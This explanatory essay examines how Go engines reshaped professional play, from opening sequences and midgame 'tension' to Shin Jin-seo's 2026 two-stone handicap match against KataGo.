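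Players can explain part of the change. In the old sequence, the invader finished with an exchange along the second line that made the corner safe but also repaired the weak points in the defender's wall. Engines usually skip that exchange and play elsewhere. The invader still takes the corner, but also keeps the initiative and leaves weaknesses in the wall to attack later.

Players can learn what to look for from this explanation, and a person could have given it without an engine. It does not show that the corner and the initiative are worth more than a weakened wall. Whether they are depends on stones on the sides and in neighbouring corners, and on fights that may start 50 moves later. Professionals now trust the exchange largely because engines rate it well and it has worked in their own games.

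MIT FutureTech's *Standing on the Shoulders of AI* summarises a study of 69,974 professional games from 2003 to 2021. After engines became stronger than people, professionals significantly changed their first move and first invasion in each quarter of the board, and adopted different standard sequences. A professional quoted by DeepMind (2017) said that AlphaGo's play "makes us feel more free", but the study found that professionals used a narrower range of moves overall, with many making the same new choices.

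The narrower range is consistent with the rise in novelty. If most players replace the old sequences with the same few new ones, their games diverge from past games earlier and also become more alike. Combining those few sequences in different corners still produces new board positions.

The change looks smaller over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed unusually quickly in 2018, but the pace soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The slower pace means that openings had settled down again, not that players had returned to the old ones. Beheim also compared the first 50 moves of games and found no new families of openings after AlphaGo, whereas Japanese professionals had created many in the 1930s.

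Beheim's main measure cannot detect the 3-3 invasion, which comes after the first two moves, but his results show that engines kept the broad outline of human openings. Programs that learned without human games also came to prefer many of the starting moves that people had settled on over centuries, so the old players' judgement was better than people imply when they talk of a revolution.

### Using an engine to test a theory

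Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, described a more active way of learning in an August 2026 interview with Frank Lantz. Morse forms a theory, such as that a certain change would gain half a point, and checks it with KataGo. If KataGo rates the change as a three-point loss, he tries to work out why and revises the theory. This trains judgement because the player must predict the answer before seeing it. Morse thinks weaker players often skip the prediction and just look up the engine's answer.

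According to Morse, the main lesson of the engines' openings is that a player can leave almost any standard sequence unfinished when something elsewhere matters more. Players can't learn this from a list of sequences, because the right moment to leave depends on the whole board. Morse also reports that in his commentaries Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, sometimes rejects a KataGo recommendation as a mistake. A player who only copied the engine would have no basis for doing that, although Morse doesn't show that Shin was right.

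Even a player who studies with KataGo regularly can misread it. Morse thought that KataGo, in a game against itself, had missed a clever tactic that came about 50 moves later. The person who ran the game checked the engine's data and told Morse that KataGo had accounted for the tactic. It had apparently chosen the line anyway, as the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point. Morse could understand the tactic once it appeared, but had not been able to tell what the earlier move was for.

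Commentators have a similar difficulty. Kwak (2026), in *When AI Becomes Routine*, studied about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary from 2016 to 2025. In a sample of recent television broadcasts, a graph of the engine's estimate was on screen about 98% of the time. Commentators increasingly included the engine's evaluations in their own descriptions of the game, so viewers often could not tell whose judgement they were hearing. Sometimes commentators distinguished the two, as when one said that a move would bring the player's chances to 55%, "but a human cannot really play it that way".

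That commentator thought the move was good but doubted that a person could handle what followed. A player who copied it would reach a position that only the engine could play well. Commentary is weak evidence of what professionals understand, because professionals simplify for an audience, but this is a real limit on copying.

### Keeping more of the board unsettled

If professionals learned something general from engines, their play in the middle of the game should also have changed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for such a change in games from 1980 to 2026. They had KataGo forecast who would own each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. After many repetitions, they combined these links into one number, called tension, which is high when a single move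 could affect many parts of the board.

After 2016, professionals kept tension higher through the middle of the game than their predecessors had, close to the level of Leela Zero. Memorised corner sequences could not easily explain this, because the difference lasts long after the opening. The researchers think engines taught players not to simplify positions too early.

The dates don't fit that explanation well. Tension was already rising around 2008, when the best programs were still far too weak to teach professionals much. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, so engines may have sped up a change that was under way. High tension is not in itself a sign of skill, since beginners' games had more of it than random play did. Professionals also made errors more often as fights accumulated. People may have learned to enter the kind of position that engines prefer without learning to play it as well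 as engines do.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The three-game match between Shin and KataGo in July 2026 tested how well the strongest human student of engines could play against one. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), Shin studies with AI for more than ten hours a day, and 37.5% of his moves match an engine's recommendation, compared with an average of 28.5%. In practice, he had never beaten an engine giving him two stones and had won only with three.

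In the match, Shin received two stones, which he placed before KataGo's first move. KataGo got half a point of compensation for playing second, instead of the usual 6.5 or 7.5. Morse values Shin's advantage at about 18 points. KataGo ran on four graphics cards, and the rules barred it from searching during Shin's turns. Its handicap mode, which chooses moves likely to trouble a weaker opponent, was off. Players could resign only if they were at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

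On the third move of the first game, KataGo approached a corner from three spaces away, a distance that players rarely choose. Shin said afterwards that the move had undone all his preparation and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. He took it as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him rather than just look for the best moves, so he became too cautious. His lead shrank gradually until a slip at move 90 forced him to attack a white group in the centre. The attack failed, and he eventually resigned.

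Morse finds the third move puzzling, because KataGo would hardly ever choose it with the handicap mode off. KataGo's search has a small random element, which could have produced the move. Nobody has shown that the move was especially good. Like AlphaGo's shoulder hit in 2016, it clearly unsettled the opponent, but Shin's game suffered largely because of how he interpreted it.

In the second game, Shin steered the lower right corner into one of the longest and most complicated joseki. Morse explains that KataGo treats such a corner as a difficult fight in which the opponent will probably make a mistake, because it does not account for people memorising sequences. Shin had learned the correct answers from KataGo and played them without error. The sequence also filled a large part of the board, leaving less room for KataGo to catch up. Later he survived a middle-game fight, which Morse believes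 no human had done against a top engine in such a match.

Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. He lost only about seven points of his starting advantage, and he gave some of those up on purpose to settle positions that might have become complicated. For comparison, Morse estimates that professionals win about 10% of their casual two-stone games against FineArt, a strong Chinese engine, usually by no more than 3.5 points. Those games allow only a minute per move.

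Copying helped in the second game, but the third required judgement about which parts of the board to settle and how many points to give up to settle them. Shin could give up points because he started ahead. In an even game, giving up seven points for safety would normally lose.

PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out Shin's two-stone handicap. His win therefore does not show that people have caught up with engines, and three games are too few to show that he would usually win on these terms. The match also can't show how much studying with AI helped him, because nobody knows how a champion from 2015 would have done with the same two stones. The sponsors plan to hold a match every year and may turn on some of KataGo's disabled settings, which would give a better idea of the gap between people and engines.

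Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but could read out two lines, find himself seven points ahead in one and nine in the other, and still not know which position was really better. This is one teacher's opinion about a match in which the engine had only 20 seconds a move. But it fits the game records, which show that over ten years engines have improved professionals' openings far more than their later decisions.
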